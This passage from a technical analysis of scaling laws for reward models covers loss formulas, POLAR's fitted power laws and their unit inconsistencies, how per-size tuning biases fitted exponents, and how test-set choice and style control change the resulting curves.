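The loss falls to E + B/D^β with unlimited parameters and to E + A/N^α with unlimited data. It reaches E only when both are unlimited, and E is then the floor, provided that the model family can represent the true preferences.

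Multiplying the two power laws, as in E + A · N^(−α) · D^(−β), gives very different limits, because the loss approaches E if either variable grows indefinitely. A reward model with 13 million parameters could then approach the lowest possible loss, given enough pairs. That seems implausible, because a small model cannot represent everything that could be learned from the data.

The added form has a less obvious weakness. It predicts that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, which is the assumption that the helpfulness equation makes about accuracy. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 language-model training runs. If the effects simply added up, the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to N and D would be zero. They found that it was mostly negative, meaning that larger models gained more from extra data. They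 proposed

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which reduces to the added form when k = 1 and gives larger models a bigger benefit from data when k is below 1. On models larger than those in the fit, the average error was 0.47%, against 1.48% for the added form. When both model size and data went beyond the fitted range, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on one set of runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other.

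This formula has six constants, so a reward-model study would need many combinations of model size and data to fit it. Giving size and data the same exponent removes one constant. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Small-Scale Experiments* with language models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The shared exponent slightly improved predictions for a 268-million-parameter model but worsened them for models of 67 to 134 million.

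Both formulas also assume that a larger model is never worse. Bryant and Liu drop this assumption by using

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

in their saturating curve, where T counts all training examples including repeats and D counts only distinct ones. The last term represents overfitting. For a fixed dataset, it makes the best achievable loss rise again beyond some model size. This could matter for reward models trained for several passes on a small set of human labels. In 18 extrapolation tests on image, physics and language tasks, their formula had the lowest median error in 16, typically by a factor of 1.5 over the best of five rivals. None of the tests involved reward models.

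### How fast the excess loss could fall

Statistical theory provides a benchmark for the exponent. Suppose a reward model has d adjustable numbers, and some setting of them gives exactly the true preference probability for every pair. Statisticians call such a model correctly specified. If it is trained on M independent pairs by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, its expected excess loss is approximately

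d/(2M).

The result comes from a quadratic approximation. Near the true setting θ, the excess loss of an estimate θ̂ is about ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ), where the matrix I measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The estimation errors have covariance I⁻¹/M. The two matrices cancel on average, so each of the d directions contributes 1/(2M), whatever its curvature. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) states this result and says that no other method can improve on it as M becomes large.

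The loss therefore equals a constant floor plus an excess that follows a power law with an exponent of 1. For example, if a team freezes a language model and learns only a linear score from its 4,096 internal features, the benchmark gives an excess loss of 0.026 with 80,000 pairs. Doubling the number of pairs halves the excess.

The formula requires many more pairs than adjustable parameters, d. With a linear score, the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, and is larger when the labels depend strongly on the features. If d counted every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula would give an excess loss of 135 after 26 million pairs, while a model that gives every response a 50% chance of being preferred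 has a total loss of 0.69. The formula is therefore not a useful guide for a fully trained large model unless the model's effective number of parameters is far smaller than its number of weights.

*Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) splits the expected error into a fixed part, due to the wrong model, and a part that still shrinks in proportion to 1/M. If no setting of a fixed model is exactly right, the loss therefore levels off at a higher constant without any reduction in the exponent.

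Smaller exponents suggest that the model keeps learning new things. Zhao and Ren describe a simple version in which the feature of rank r appears in the training data with probability proportional to r^(−ζ), and missing it adds a loss proportional to r^(−β). If one appearance is enough to learn a feature, the excess loss falls with an exponent of (β − 1)/ζ, which is 0.18 when β = 1.2 and ζ = 1.1. In preference data, the rare features might be unusual kinds of mistake that appear in only a few pairs.

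Leaving out the constant can also produce a small exponent. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a correctly specified model has d = 1,000. Its loss is 0.600 after 5,000 pairs and 0.510 after 50,000. A pure power law fitted to those two values has an exponent of only 0.07, although the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 1.

### POLAR's power laws

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* fitted pure power laws to the pre-training loss of reward models trained with its method, POLAR. To create a training example, the researchers picked two language models at random from a large pool. The first wrote two continuations of a text and the second wrote one. Given one of the first model's continuations as a reference, the reward model had to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's.

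The training objective is a Bradley-Terry loss, so guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The labels record which model wrote the text rather than what people prefer, so a forecast of the pre-training loss does not by itself forecast preference accuracy. After this pre-training alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, and fine-tuning on human rankings raised this to 74.0%.

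For the scaling study, the team trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens (pieces of words). They obtained

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425), with R² = 0.9886,

L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342), with R² = 0.9912,

where N is the number of parameters and C is what the paper calls the optimal training compute. R² is the share of the variation in the losses that the curve accounts for. The compute curve uses losses recorded throughout each run, while the size curve compares the five models. Doubling the parameters lowers the predicted loss by 2.9%, and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. Under the size curve, halving the loss would take a model 12 million times larger.

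N in this fit is almost certainly measured in single parameters, although the paper does not state the units and measures N in millions in a separate formula for the learning rate. If N were in millions, the curve would give a loss of 0.762 for the smallest model and 0.671 for the largest, and every model below about 467 million parameters would do worse than guessing. With N in single parameters, the losses are 0.424 and 0.373.

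The compute curve fails the same check. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.2 × 10^20 operations for 1 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens. The compute curve predicts a loss of 0.477 at that compute, but the size curve predicts 0.373 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Rounding in the published constants is too small to explain the gap, so the paper may count compute differently or use different losses for the two curves. The compute exponent is still meaningful, because changing the units changes only the coefficient, but predicting a loss from the formula requires knowing the units.

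Neither curve has a constant, even though the true floor is probably above zero. Of the 131 base models (language models without instruction training) in the pool, 78 were checkpoints of a single model. If the researchers drew both models uniformly from these 131, about 35% of the examples would compare two checkpoints of the same model. Neighbouring checkpoints produce very similar text, so even an ideal reward model could not always tell them apart.

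The team later trained POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens and had seven times the parameters and 67 times the tokens of the largest run in the scaling study. The paper shows the losses of both models falling steadily during training but does not compare them with the fitted curves.

### Three curves through the same two points

The size curve shows how little a good fit may reveal about larger models. Take its values at 50 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.4237 and 0.3730, and draw three curves through both:

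- the pure power law, 0.9 · N^(−0.0425);
- a log-linear loss, which falls by 0.0389 with each tenfold increase in size;
- a power law plus constant, 0.30 + 2.8 · N^(−0.176).

The constant of 0.30 is only an illustration. The points are on the published curve and are not measured losses.

| Parameters | Pure power law | Log-linear | Constant of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
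| 224 million | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.395 |
| 1 billion | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| 7 billion | 0.343 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| 70 billion | 0.311 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
| 1 trillion | 0.278 | 0.256 | 0.322 |

Between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, the curves never differ by more than 0.0034. At 7 billion, the gap between the highest and lowest predictions is 0.012, and at 1 trillion it is 0.065. The differences look larger in terms of model size. Reaching a loss of 0.33 would take about 13 billion parameters on the log-linear curve, 18 billion on the pure power law and 157 billion on the curve with a constant.

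A 7-billion-parameter run could help choose between the curves, but only if the noise in its loss is well below 0.01. Even then, it would mostly test for a constant, because the log-linear curve and the pure power law still differ by only 0.003 at that size.

### Why a high R² does not settle it

Suppose the curve with a constant of 0.30 is exactly right, and a researcher trains five models evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Without noise, a pure power law fitted to their losses has an R² of 0.997 and an exponent of 0.0425, the same exponent as POLAR's. A log-linear fit has an R² of 0.994. Both curves are wrong, yet both have a higher R² than the 0.9886 of POLAR's size curve on real data.

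R² is so high because it compares the errors with the total variation in the losses. The loss falls by about 0.05 over this range, and any smooth decreasing curve can account for most of that fall. In the noiseless example, the pure power law is off by at most 0.0014 for any model. With similarly spaced models, POLAR's R² implies a typical error of about 0.002, which is large enough to hide the bend that a constant would cause.

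A curve with a higher R² can still predict less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues compared their simple power law for log accuracy with a more flexible curve whose slope could change once. The flexible curve had a higher average R² on the fitted runs (0.993 against 0.986) but a larger error on runs with more compute (2.7% against 2.0%).

Sometimes the data show that a constant is necessary. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of public language models. Leaving out the constant increased the squared error almost tenfold and changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. On logarithmic axes, the losses therefore followed a curve rather than a straight line. A researcher could test POLAR for the same bend by checking whether the smallest and largest models lie above the fitted line and the middle ones below it. With only five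 models, though, noise could easily produce or hide that pattern.

### The constant trades off against the exponent

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of a power law plus constant is

−α · (L − E)/L.

The slope is therefore the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the constant. In the example with a constant of 0.30, the loss at 224 million parameters is 0.395, of which 24% is above the constant. Multiplying 0.176 by 0.24 gives 0.042, almost the same as the slope of the pure power law. Fitting a narrow range of model sizes gives a good estimate of this product but poor estimates of its two factors.

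The next table shows the exponent needed to pass through the same two POLAR points with different constants.

| Constant | Exponent | Loss at 224 million | Loss at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.398 | 0.278 |
| 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.397 | 0.284 |
| 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.397 | 0.296 |
| 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 0.306 |
| 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.395 | 0.322 |
| 0.35 | 0.388 | 0.391 | 0.352 |

A constant of 0.35 would lower the middle of the curve by about 0.006 compared with the pure power law, a difference that five accurate measurements might detect. Raising the constant from 0 to 0.30 shifts the middle by less than 0.003 but quadruples the exponent. As models grow, the power-law term shrinks and the prediction depends more on the constant, which small models determine least well. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss from small experiments compounds small errors.

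This trade-off affects real fits. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to language-model losses and obtained exponents from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on the range allowed for the constant. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped all the nearly optimal fits to an artificial dataset and found that they formed a long, curved region in which a change in one parameter compensates for changes in the others. They then looked for curves that fitted four published sets of language-model runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure did. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that difference came from the standard procedure failing to find the best fit, and the rest came from ambiguity in the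 data.

Any theoretical interpretation of the exponent has the same problem. In one of Zhao and Ren's models, a network divides the space of possible inputs into cells and learns a simple approximation in each. Under their simplest assumptions, the bound on excess loss falls as N^(−2/d), where d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. An exponent of 0.0425 would suggest about 47 dimensions, while an exponent of 0.176 would suggest about 11. Both exponents fit the POLAR points, so the fit provides little information about the complexity of the task.

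### Measuring the constant with repeated labels

A researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by estimating the floor from the labels, without using any reward model. The method is to have several people label each test pair independently. With p again the share of people who prefer response a, let t = 2p − 1, so that t is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. The floor is then

log 2 − (average of t²)/2 − (average of t⁴)/12 − (average of t⁶)/30 − …

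Agreement between two labellers, which gave the earlier rough range for the floor, determines only the average of t². Four labels per pair also give the average of t⁴, because the product of four independent labels, each counted as +1 if the person prefers a and −1 otherwise, has expected value t⁴. The remaining terms are small and bounded.

In the earlier example dataset with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the true floor is 0.499. Given enough pairs, two labels per pair would narrow the possible range for the floor to 0.457–0.512, and four would narrow it to 0.487–0.500. With 5,000 pairs and two labels each, sampling error would add about 0.007 of uncertainty.

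A more obvious method is to calculate the entropy directly from each pair's vote shares and average the results. This underestimates the floor, because a small sample of votes often looks more unanimous than the population is. For contested pairs with m votes each, the error is about 1/(2m), so ten votes per pair give an estimate about 0.05 too low, which may be as large as the excess loss being measured.

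A researcher who already knows the constant has to fit only the coefficient and exponent. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* cautions that subtracting the constant requires an extremely accurate estimate of it, especially for the best models. If a model's loss is 0.02 above the constant, an error of 0.01 in the constant changes that difference by half. It is safer to fit the curve with several plausible values of the constant and report how much the predictions change.

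The extra labels must come from the same kind of people, following the same instructions, as the original test labels. They measure only the floor. In a study that varies model size with a fixed number of pairs, the fitted constant should be higher than the floor, so repeated labels give only a lower limit on the constant. In the joint formula for parameters and data, they can determine the constant itself, as long as the model family can represent the true preferences.

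POLAR's pre-training labels record which model wrote each text, so more human labels would not help find the floor of its pre-training loss. The researchers could instead calculate how likely each model in the pool was to write each continuation. Bayes' rule would then give the best possible prediction for every example, and the average loss of those predictions would be the floor.

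## Recipes that change with scale

A fitted exponent for model size measures the effect of size alone only if nothing else that affects the loss changes with size. Researchers can use an identical recipe for every model or tune the recipe equally well for every model. These approaches can give different curves, because settings that work well for a small model may work poorly for a large one. Bryant and Liu state that the constants in their formula apply to a single architecture, training distribution and recipe, including the procedure for choosing settings. They reduced each of five published collections of language-model runs to a single recipe before refitting it.

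### How a small tuning error changes the exponent

Researchers most often tune the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. On POLAR's fitted curve, the loss falls from 0.424 at 50 million parameters to 0.373 at 1 billion, with an exponent of 0.0425. If poor settings add 0.005 to the loss of the largest model, the exponent calculated from the two ends drops to 0.038. The table shows what happens when the error occurs elsewhere.

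| Models with 0.005 added to their loss | Exponent | Forecast loss at 7 billion | Parameters needed for a loss of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 0.343 | 18 billion |
| Largest | 0.038 | 0.351 | 35 billion |
| Smallest | 0.046 | 0.341 | 14 billion |
| Both | 0.042 | 0.348 | 25 billion |

Equally imperfect tuning at both ends hardly changes the exponent, although it still raises the forecast. Unequal tuning tilts the curve.

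The problem would probably not be visible on the graph. A least-squares fit to five evenly spaced models gives an exponent of 0.039 and passes within 0.002 of the badly tuned point, because a point at the end of the range strongly influences the slope of the line. That gap is about as large as the typical error of POLAR's own fit.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 language-model laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both estimated how the best model size grows with the compute budget C. If the best size is proportional to C^a, Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a of about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model is 7.6 times larger if a = 0.88 and 3.2 times larger if a = 0.5.

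Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the gap to its causes. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text collections, starting close to the 2020 recipe and correcting it in stages.

| Recipe | Exponent a, first collection | Exponent a, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 recipe | 0.864 | 0.835 |
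| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction is to count the computation in the output layer. The 2020 paper left this out, which understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

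The second concerns warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 recipe used about 1.6 billion tokens of warmup at every size, so small models had to train on more text than was otherwise optimal just to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

Batch size caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens per batch, the smallest compute-optimal runs updated their weights only a few hundred times. Smaller batches helped only after the team also changed a setting that controls how the optimiser averages past gradients.

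Hoffmann's team had blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate towards the end of training. But matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final recipe gave an exponent of 0.5 without any decay. So their explanation was mostly wrong, although decay does lower the loss.

All of these fits had an R² of at least 0.993, including those with exponents above 0.8. A recipe that works better at some sizes than others can produce a very straight line with the wrong slope.

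Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at low budgets but barely changed it at high ones. The small runs had been the badly tuned ones, as in the third row of the earlier table. A power law plus constant extrapolated well in the tuned experiment but poorly in the others. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend indicates good settings. It is a useful sign but not proof, because a tuning error that grows smoothly with size can also produce a smooth trend.

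Errors in counting parameters can do similar damage if they vary with size. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts behind the 2022 law in four ways. The main results held under sizable changes but were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. An additive error matters more for a small model because it is a larger share of the parameter count.

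Reward models have a tiny output layer, but they still store an embedding for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions take 150 million parameters, a quarter of a 600-million-parameter model. Embeddings with 8,000 dimensions take 1.2 billion, less than 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model. Excluding embeddings from the parameter counts would lower an exponent fitted to these two models by about 5%.

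### Formulas for the settings

Developers can tune large models without a compute-intensive search by finding the best settings at small scale and extrapolating them. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the best batch size for language models rises with both model size and the amount of text, and that the two effects reinforce each other. The project tested its formula on 1.7-billion-parameter models that it had left out of the fit.

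*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a larger jump in scale. It tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes with four model sizes at each computing budget, then fitted power laws for the best settings at budgets from 10^14 to 10^16 operations. At 10^17, the predicted settings performed close to the best ones in the search. The usual advice to lower the learning rate as compute grows did not hold, so a team that followed it could have tuned its largest models worst.

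These formulas have the same weaknesses as other scaling fits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fitted one to language models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters and found that it depended strongly on the validation data and the type of curve. At the same batch size, this formula gave a learning rate of 5.1 × 10^(−4), while another developer's gave roughly 3.2 × 10^(−4) after an approximate conversion between their schedules.

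### POLAR's tuning and its two released models

The most detailed tuning formulas for reward models come from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Its authors started from base models of 100 million to 924 million parameters and trained them as reward models on varying amounts of data. They kept the batch size at 256, tried learning rates from 5 × 10^(−6) to 10^(−4), fitted a smooth curve to the losses and took its lowest point. A second search covered batch sizes from 128 to 1,024. The results were

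learning rate = 0.0002306 · N^0.01125 · D_p^(−0.66587) · D_rm^0.33916,

batch size = 31.9032 · N^0.06944 · D_rm^0.52997,

where N is the number of parameters, D_p the number of tokens used to pre-train the base model and D_rm the number used for POLAR's reward pre-training.

The paper says that all three quantities are in millions, but the token counts must be in billions. With tokens in millions, the formulas would give the 1.8-billion-parameter model a learning rate of 1.5 × 10^(−6) and a batch size of about 79,000. With tokens in billions, they give 1.4 × 10^(−5) and 2,020, close to the reported 1.4 × 10^(−5) and 1,940.

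Model size has little effect in either formula. Doubling it raises the learning rate by 0.8% and the batch size by 5%. Doubling the reward pre-training data raises the learning rate by 26% and the batch size by 44%. Doubling the base model's pre-training data lowers the learning rate by 37%. This suggests that one learning rate can suit many model sizes if the token counts are equal, although a ninefold range of sizes is weak evidence for much larger models.

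The released models use batch sizes two to four times the largest one tested in the searches. During the batch-size search, the team scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. The smaller released model's learning rate matches the formula without that scaling, even though its batch size is 7.6 times the baseline of 256.

The two models also differ in much more than size.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
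|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
| Base pre-training tokens | 2.5 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
| Reward pre-training tokens | 0.94 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Learning rate in reward pre-training | 1.4 × 10^(−5) | 1.67 × 10^(−5) |
| Batch size in reward pre-training | 1,940 | 4,343 |
| Learning rate in fine-tuning on human rankings | 1 × 10^(−5) | 2 × 10^(−5) |

The larger model's reward pre-training took roughly 15 times as much compute. If its loss followed the published compute curve, it would be 8.8% lower than the smaller model's. Plotting the two losses against size alone would attribute the whole improvement to having 3.9 times as many parameters and give an exponent of 0.068 instead of 0.0425.

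### What public base models bring with them

Most teams build reward models from public language models, so they inherit training choices they did not make. If the larger models in a family were trained on more text, a scaling curve over model size includes the benefit of that text. POLAR's formula also suggests that base models with more pre-training need lower learning rates, so using the same rate for the whole family would tune some models better than others.

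Distillation has the opposite effect on the slope. Developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, which can make the small model better than ordinary training would. If this lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.005 in the earlier example, the exponent would fall from 0.043 to 0.039. Someone might then conclude that reward models gain little from size, even though the small model improved by learning from a larger one.

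A researcher cannot remove these differences by tuning the reward-model stage. Pre-training a model family with a single recipe would avoid them, but that takes far more compute. A researcher with less compute can fit the curve separately to two public families and check whether the exponents agree. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, because both developers may have treated their small models in the same way.

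### One setting for every size

Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10^(−6) and a batch size of about 10,000 pairs for all their reward models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for 1,536 steps, or one pass over 15 million pairs. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then stayed constant.

They tested these choices only on the 7-billion-parameter model. Learning rates of 10^(−6), 3 × 10^(−6) and 10^(−5) gave similar results, and the middle one did slightly better. This is good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model is not sensitive to the exact rate, and it makes a large error at the other sizes less likely. But the 1.5- and 72-billion-parameter models may still have a different best rate or a narrower range of good ones.

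The batch-size test is harder to interpret. The team compared batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs and found that larger batches worked better, which they attributed to more accurate estimates of the loss. But every run made 256 updates, so runs with the smallest batch size used 640,000 pairs in total, while those with the largest used 10.2 million. The extra data alone could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of batch size, the runs would need to use the same total number of pairs, with the learning rate retuned for each batch size.

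During development, Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10^(−6) for models with 8 billion parameters and 4 × 10^(−6) for the other sizes. For the final runs, they followed Wang and colleagues and used a learning rate of 3 × 10^(−6) and a batch size of 10,240 for every model. If the smallest Qwen3 models needed a higher rate, part of the large gain from the first increase in size came from better tuning. That would help explain why the gain per doubling fell across that family, but testing this would require a learning-rate sweep at the smallest size.

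### Learning rates tied to pre-training

Bai and colleagues kept the ratios between learning rates constant across model sizes, rather than the rates themselves. Their reward models trained in three phases, first on predicting text, then on preference pairs built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on crowdworkers' comparisons. The second phase used a tenth of the first phase's learning rate, and the third used a hundredth. Developers usually give larger language models lower rates, so this rule carries over some of the tuning already done for each size. It works if the best ratios are the same at every size.

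The D in the helpfulness equation counts only the crowdworkers' pairs, although the models had already learned from many other pairs in the second phase. A team that skips that phase should expect lower accuracy with few pairs, and perhaps a steeper improvement as it adds more.

Results from Wang and colleagues point in that direction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either about 7,000 or about 800,000 preference pairs, with and without first training it on forum votes. On a test of crowd preferences, the model fine-tuned on the larger dataset was 2.9 points more accurate without the forum training and 1.9 points more accurate with it. The two datasets come from different sources, so these differences do not isolate the effect of dataset size.

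### Passes, updates and checkpoints

The data axis has the same problem when other quantities change along it. Suppose a team trains for four passes on 10,000 pairs and one pass on 80,000. The number of distinct pairs grows eightfold, but the number of examples the model processes only doubles. A curve plotted against distinct pairs would mix the benefit of new data with the effect of less repetition. Bryant and Liu's formula treats the two quantities separately, but fitting it requires runs that vary the number of passes at a fixed dataset size. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the number of adjustments and the number of prompts also rose with the number of pairs.

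Bai and colleagues took their data points from checkpoints within each run. This method is less suitable when the learning rate falls during training, because a checkpoint taken 20,000 pairs into a longer run has a higher learning rate than a run that finishes at 20,000 pairs. At a high rate, each batch keeps changing the model's parameters by large amounts, and lowering the rate lets them settle at a lower loss.

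Checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, as in Bai and colleagues' runs, are at least comparable with each other. In Wang and colleagues' training, the learning rate was still rising for roughly the first 1.5 million pairs, so checkpoints from that period do not belong on the same curve as later ones. If a run ends by decaying the learning rate, its last point will fall below the trend of the others and make progress seem to speed up.

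A constant learning rate may also give the wrong slope. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered language models' loss more at larger compute budgets. If reward models behave the same way, a curve fitted to checkpoints trained without decay will underestimate how much runs with decay gain from more data. However, decay hardly changed the best division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, so its effect depends on the question being studied.

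When Wang and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter model, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. All later checkpoints come from that same run, so together they count as only one observation of the drop. Separate runs could show whether it happens reliably and after the same amount of data.

In three of their four experiments, Bryant and Liu used an alternative to separate runs that takes less compute. They trained one model at a constant learning rate, saved copies along the way and trained each copy a little further while lowering its learning rate. A team that wants finished models at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 pairs would process 150,000 pairs in total with separate runs. If the learning rate is lowered over the last fifth of each run, one shared run with four branches would process 94,000. The branches are not independent, so the team should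 repeat at least one of them from a new start.

### Fixed settings or separate tuning

Fixed settings are easy to reproduce. They suit a team that plans to train its next model with the same learning rate and batch size, because the results show how that recipe scales, including any damage from poor settings. Fixed settings are less suitable for isolating the effect of size or for forecasting a carefully tuned run.

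Tuning every size separately is closer to what those claims require, but tuning the largest models takes a lot of compute. In a study of five models evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, trying two more learning rates for just the largest model would more than double the study's compute. For language models, Porian and colleagues' search for good settings took more compute than one of their scaling experiments with a constant learning rate. They estimated afterwards that a search limited to models of 57 million parameters or fewer would have found similar settings with about a fourteenth of that compute.

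Separate tuning can itself introduce a bias when small models get more attempts. If 49 settings are equally good and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest of the 49 losses will be about 0.0045 below the average by luck. A large model with only one run gets no such advantage. The resulting bias is almost as large as in the first example of poor tuning, and it also makes the exponent too small. Fitting a smooth curve to the losses, as the POLAR team did, reduces this bias. Retraining the chosen setting with a new random seed and reporting only that loss removes it.

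When compute for tuning is limited, most reward-model studies do best to tune at two or three small sizes, extrapolate the settings, and then test learning rates three times higher and three times lower at both ends of the size range. If neither improves the loss by more than the variation between seeds, a fixed or extrapolated recipe is probably good enough. If one does, the team should correct the settings before fitting the curve. If retraining the largest model would take too much compute, refitting the curve without it shows how much the exponent depends on that one, possibly badly tuned, run.

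## How the test set changes the curve

Even with a fixed training recipe, the scaling curve for a set of reward models depends on the held-out pairs used to test them. The same models may improve steadily on one test set, stay level on another and get worse on a third.

### One set of models, many test sets

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million forum pairs and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets. Three adversarial sets pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Six objective sets pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in coding, mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The three subjective sets record the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website for comparing chatbots), of trained annotators in the dataset HelpSteer2,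 and of GPT-4 in a benchmark called RMB.

The table shows how the loss changed as training data increased. The last row gives results for an additional test set that the paper discusses only in an appendix.

| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | fell | fell | fell |
| Objective | improved on none | fell slightly on two, rose on harder ones | fell on all six |
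| Subjective | did not fall | did not fall | did not fall |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | fell | levelled off | rose |

Accuracy on held-out forum pairs rose with both data and model size. A team that tested only on those pairs would expect more data to help, even though the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose with more data.

The largest model got worse on harmlessness, the opposite of the objective results. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of prompts. On a related benchmark, the loss fell and then levelled off for harmful requests, but rose late in training for harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

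HelpSteer2 shows this more directly. Its annotators rated every response on five qualities, so the rating that determines the preferred response can change while the responses stay the same. When that rating was verbosity or complexity, the loss rose with more training because the models came to rely less on length.

### Power laws without exponents

The paper describes the falling curves as power laws but gives no exponent, coefficient or measure of fit. Its main graph plots the loss against the log of the amount of data. If the loss axis is linear, a straight line on that graph is a log-linear trend, and a power law would be curved. The paper later takes scaling laws to mean that steady improvement requires exponentially more data, which also describes a log-linear trend.

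Over a limited range, the two forms are as hard to tell apart as they were for POLAR's pre-training loss.

The claim that objective skills emerge in larger models rests on three sizes, with none between 7 and 72 billion parameters. As model size increases, the effect of extra data could change smoothly from harmful to helpful, crossing zero somewhere in that gap. Qwen2.5 also comes in 14- and 32-billion-parameter sizes, which *Nemotron-Cascade* used for its reward models. Training both on the same forum pairs would take about two thirds as much compute as the 72-billion-parameter run and would show whether the change is gradual.

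*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) faced the same limitation with three sizes of a newer Qwen model. It notes that a power law with a break needs at least five sizes for a stable fit, so it fits only straight lines on logarithmic axes. Most of those lines fit poorly, which the paper takes as a sign of sudden jumps. With three points and two fitted constants, ordinary noise could also produce poor fits.

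### What style control does to the numbers

People often prefer longer and more heavily formatted responses, and reward models differ in how closely they follow that preference. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues measured each response's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They calculated the relative difference in each feature between the two responses, Z, and combined it with the difference in reward-model scores, D:

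R = αD + β · Z.

They chose α and the four coefficients in β to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss of R on the test pairs. For the comparison without style control, they set β to zero but still fitted α, which amounts to refitting a temperature.

Extra coefficients can't raise the loss on the pairs used to fit them, so the style-controlled curve always lies at or below the uncontrolled one. With 1,000 pairs, four useless coefficients would lower the loss by about 0.002 on average. A lower curve is therefore not evidence of a better reward model. But the drop can be much larger for some models than for others, which changes their order.

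Suppose the longer response is more accurate in half the pairs. Annotators choose the longer response 88% of the time when it is more accurate and 50% of the time when it is less accurate. A model that scores only length and a model that scores only accuracy each match 69% of the labels, and if both are calibrated, each has a loss of 0.619. Style control lowers the accuracy model's loss to 0.530 but leaves the length model's loss unchanged, because that model's score already includes length.

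The real results show a similar pattern. On the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, the gap between the two versions of the curve widened with more data and larger models. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model moved ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it stayed slightly behind. The HelpSteer2 results barely changed, possibly because its annotators followed strict guidelines. Even with style control, more training data did not improve the subjective results.

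Style control can also change how much a larger model appears to help. The next table shows the accuracy of reward models that the team trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, without any forum data. Each cell gives the accuracy at 7 billion parameters, then at 72 billion.

| Test set | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1% to 62.2% | 63.3% to 64.8% |
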